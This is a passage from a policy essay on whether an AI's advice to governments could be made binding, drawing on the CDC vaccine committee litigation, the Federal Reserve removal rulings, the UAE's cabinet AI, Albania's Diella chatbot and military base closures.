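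In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Health Secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee and appointed replacements. He said the old committee had been a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas". The new committee weakened the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and on COVID-19 vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children by about a third, and not even the new committee voted on the change.

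The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. The government replied that the committee was a "purely advisory entity" that Kennedy could bypass. On 16 March Judge Brian Murphy ruled against the government. *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* (2026), a post in the newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist that welcomed the decision, sets out his three reasons. First, several laws tie benefits to the committee's recommendations, so the government could not change the schedule without it. Second, the new committee lacked the fair balance that the law on advisory committees requires, because only about six of its 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Third, the government had not adequately explained why it abandoned its usual procedure. Murphy suspended the new schedule, the committee's votes and the appointments of 13 members.

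Kennedy's supporters have a reasonable point about precedent. In *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, Malone and Malone (2026) note that President Joe Biden's environment chief replaced two scientific panels in 2021 and that a court rejected a challenge to the replacements. (Robert Malone was one of Kennedy's appointees.) Another appointee, Retsef Levi, asked how a judge could assess whether someone was qualified to advise on vaccines. Judge Murphy had the same difficulty as any layperson choosing between experts, and he relied on their credentials.

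The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, its lawyer said the order was stopping the committee from meeting, because a court might block any new members too. The medical groups' lawyer said the order protected public health. According to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026), the chief judge, David Barron, complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (2026) reported that the appeal was still pending later that month, when the government was seeking nominations for new members.

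The lawsuit restored the old recommendations, but it did not get the committee working again. The committee last met in December 2025. In August 2026 the FDA approved Moderna's new flu vaccine, but insurers did not have to cover it because the committee had not recommended it. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026) describes a 63-year-old man with asthma who paid $40 for the shot. If the committee recommended a new vaccine of this kind in January 2027, many plans would not have to cover it until January 2029.

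Because so many laws referred to the committee, Kennedy could not lawfully ignore it, but he also had a lot to gain by controlling it. An AI whose recommendations triggered spending would be just as tempting to control. Kennedy replaced the 17 experts publicly, and medical groups could challenge that in court, whereas a minister might change an AI's instructions without anyone noticing.

### The Federal Reserve

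President Donald Trump wanted lower interest rates and repeatedly attacked Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, for not providing them. The Fed's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause", which does not include disagreement over policy. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed. Cook denied the allegations and called them a pretext for removing someone who would not set rates as Trump wanted.

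On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Cook could stay while her lawsuit continued. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Trump had not given her a proper chance to answer the charges. He reasoned that protection from removal would mean little if presidents could act without notice or court review. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true or serious enough to justify dismissal, and the case returned to the lower courts. Trump called the ruling "strictly procedural" and promised further action (Khaleej Times, *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook*, 2026).

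The same day, the court ruled that presidents can dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will, overturning a 1935 precedent. Roberts held that the Constitution's separation of powers does not allow Congress to protect them from dismissal. Supporters think those who exercise executive power should answer to a president whom voters can remove. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the ruling could lead to "submission, instability, and even oppression", according to AP's *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026). The court made an exception for the Fed because of its history. In an earlier order, quoted in Zawya's *US Supreme Court says Fed is unique*, it had called the Fed "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity".

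These rulings would make it hard for Congress to create an AI advisor as independent as the Fed. People would have to run the AI, choose its data and approve its updates. If they worked for a new federal agency, the president could probably dismiss its head and appoint someone who would change the system.

### AI systems with official posts

Two governments have announced official posts for AI. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, ruler of Dubai and prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, said that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the federal cabinet from January 2026. It would analyse decisions as ministers made them, give technical advice, and sit on the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Such a seat ensures that ministers receive advice, which is only the first of the four steps. The announcement did not mention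 any duty to publish the advice or to explain why ministers had rejected it. Without such a duty, outsiders can hardly tell whether the system has changed a decision.

Albania seemed to go further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a chatbot named Diella as a minister who would fight corruption in public contracts. Diella already helped citizens use the government's website. Rama wanted an outsider because Albania is, in his words, a "country of cousins", where fair and transparent dealings are hard, according to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which summarises a report by The New York Times. A chatbot has no relatives to favour, and Rama described Diella as impossible to bribe.

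A year later, Diella was not yet awarding contracts. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reported that, according to the head of Albania's procurement agency, the project was still in development and officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. Prosecutors accused managers at AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, of rigging contracts worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group, and put the agency's director under house arrest. Nobody has found signs that anyone used Diella itself to rig contracts. But the people accused of corruption had controlled the system that was supposed to prevent it, and whoever controls an AI's data and instructions can use it to favour a relative.

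Opposition lawmakers challenged the decrees that mentioned Diella, and Albania's Constitutional Court rejected their case on 8 October 2026. In its reasons, published in November, the court found that Diella is a computer program without legal personality, used to process data on public contracts, and is not a minister in law, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional. The court added that AI cannot take over powers that the constitution gives to officials. Any public body that uses AI needs a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone tampers with the data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

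The title of minister has so far given Diella's output no more force than any other software's. A procurement rule could give it more. If Diella ranked the bids and officials had to accept its first choice or publish their reasons for rejecting it, that choice would be the default even without the title. An independent body would also need to control Diella's data, and AKSHI could not credibly fill that role.

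### Binding a leader to an AI's advice

A legislature could apply any of these arrangements to a superhuman advisor. It could copy the Climate Change Act by having the AI publish a yearly list of neglected risks and requiring ministers to respond within three months. For a pandemic, it could set aside money to be released when the AI's estimate of the danger passed a fixed level, unless the cabinet voted within two days to stop it and published its reasons. It could put an unpopular set of cuts to a single vote, as with a list of military bases to close. Such rules would help most when a leader accepts the advice but fears the blame, because he could follow it by doing nothing.

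These arrangements weaken accountability, since voters cannot remove the advisor. The Bank of England's arrangement partly addresses this problem. Ministers set its inflation target, the Bank chooses interest rates to meet it, and its governor must write a public letter when inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point. A parliament could similarly decide how much the country should spend to save a life and let an AI work out which measures satisfy that rule. But in many political questions, the goals are hard to separate from the means of meeting them. Negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons requires trade-offs between security, money and moral limits at every stage, and no parliament could write down in advance how to weigh them all. Strong public opposition to letting AI decide is another reason to leave such choices to politicians.

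Making advice take effect by default can also lock in mistakes. The base closures of 2005 cost about $35 billion to carry out instead of the expected $21 billion, and the government's auditors cut the estimated savings over 20 years by nearly three-quarters. Reopening the bases would have been expensive. Leaders can limit such damage if they keep a right to override the advice, but they may misuse it. Suppose an AI makes 95 good recommendations, each worth 1 unit of benefit, and 5 bad ones. An honest leader who overrides 4 of the bad ones and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the good ones loses 9.5 units of benefit. His power to override is worthwhile if each bad recommendation would do more than about 2.4 units of harm. If he instead blocks half of the good ones, mostly because they threaten his friends, that threshold rises to about 12 units. A leader's override is therefore most valuable for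 decisions that could end in disaster and that nobody can undo, such as starting a war. A strong default is safer for decisions such as stockpiling masks.

The hardest problem is getting leaders to accept such a rule. A ruler whose power depends on having no limits will refuse, but some leaders have good reasons to accept. Britain's government lowered its borrowing costs by giving up control of interest rates, and politicians can also use a binding rule to restrict their successors. The philosopher Jon Elster once compared such rules to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, but later wrote that people who write constitutions usually want to bind others.

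Members of Congress accepted the base closure procedure partly because they voted for it before anyone had drawn up a list. After 1995, when President Bill Clinton promised to preserve jobs at two bases slated for closure in California and Texas, many members no longer trusted presidents to follow the procedure fairly, and Congress allowed only one more round. The Pentagon repeatedly asked for another in the 2010s, and Congress refused. A rule that gives force to an AI's advice would probably also have to pass before the AI makes its recommendations. Once the AI has named the bases to close or the weapons to give up, the people who would lose them know it and have a strong reason to vote against the rule.
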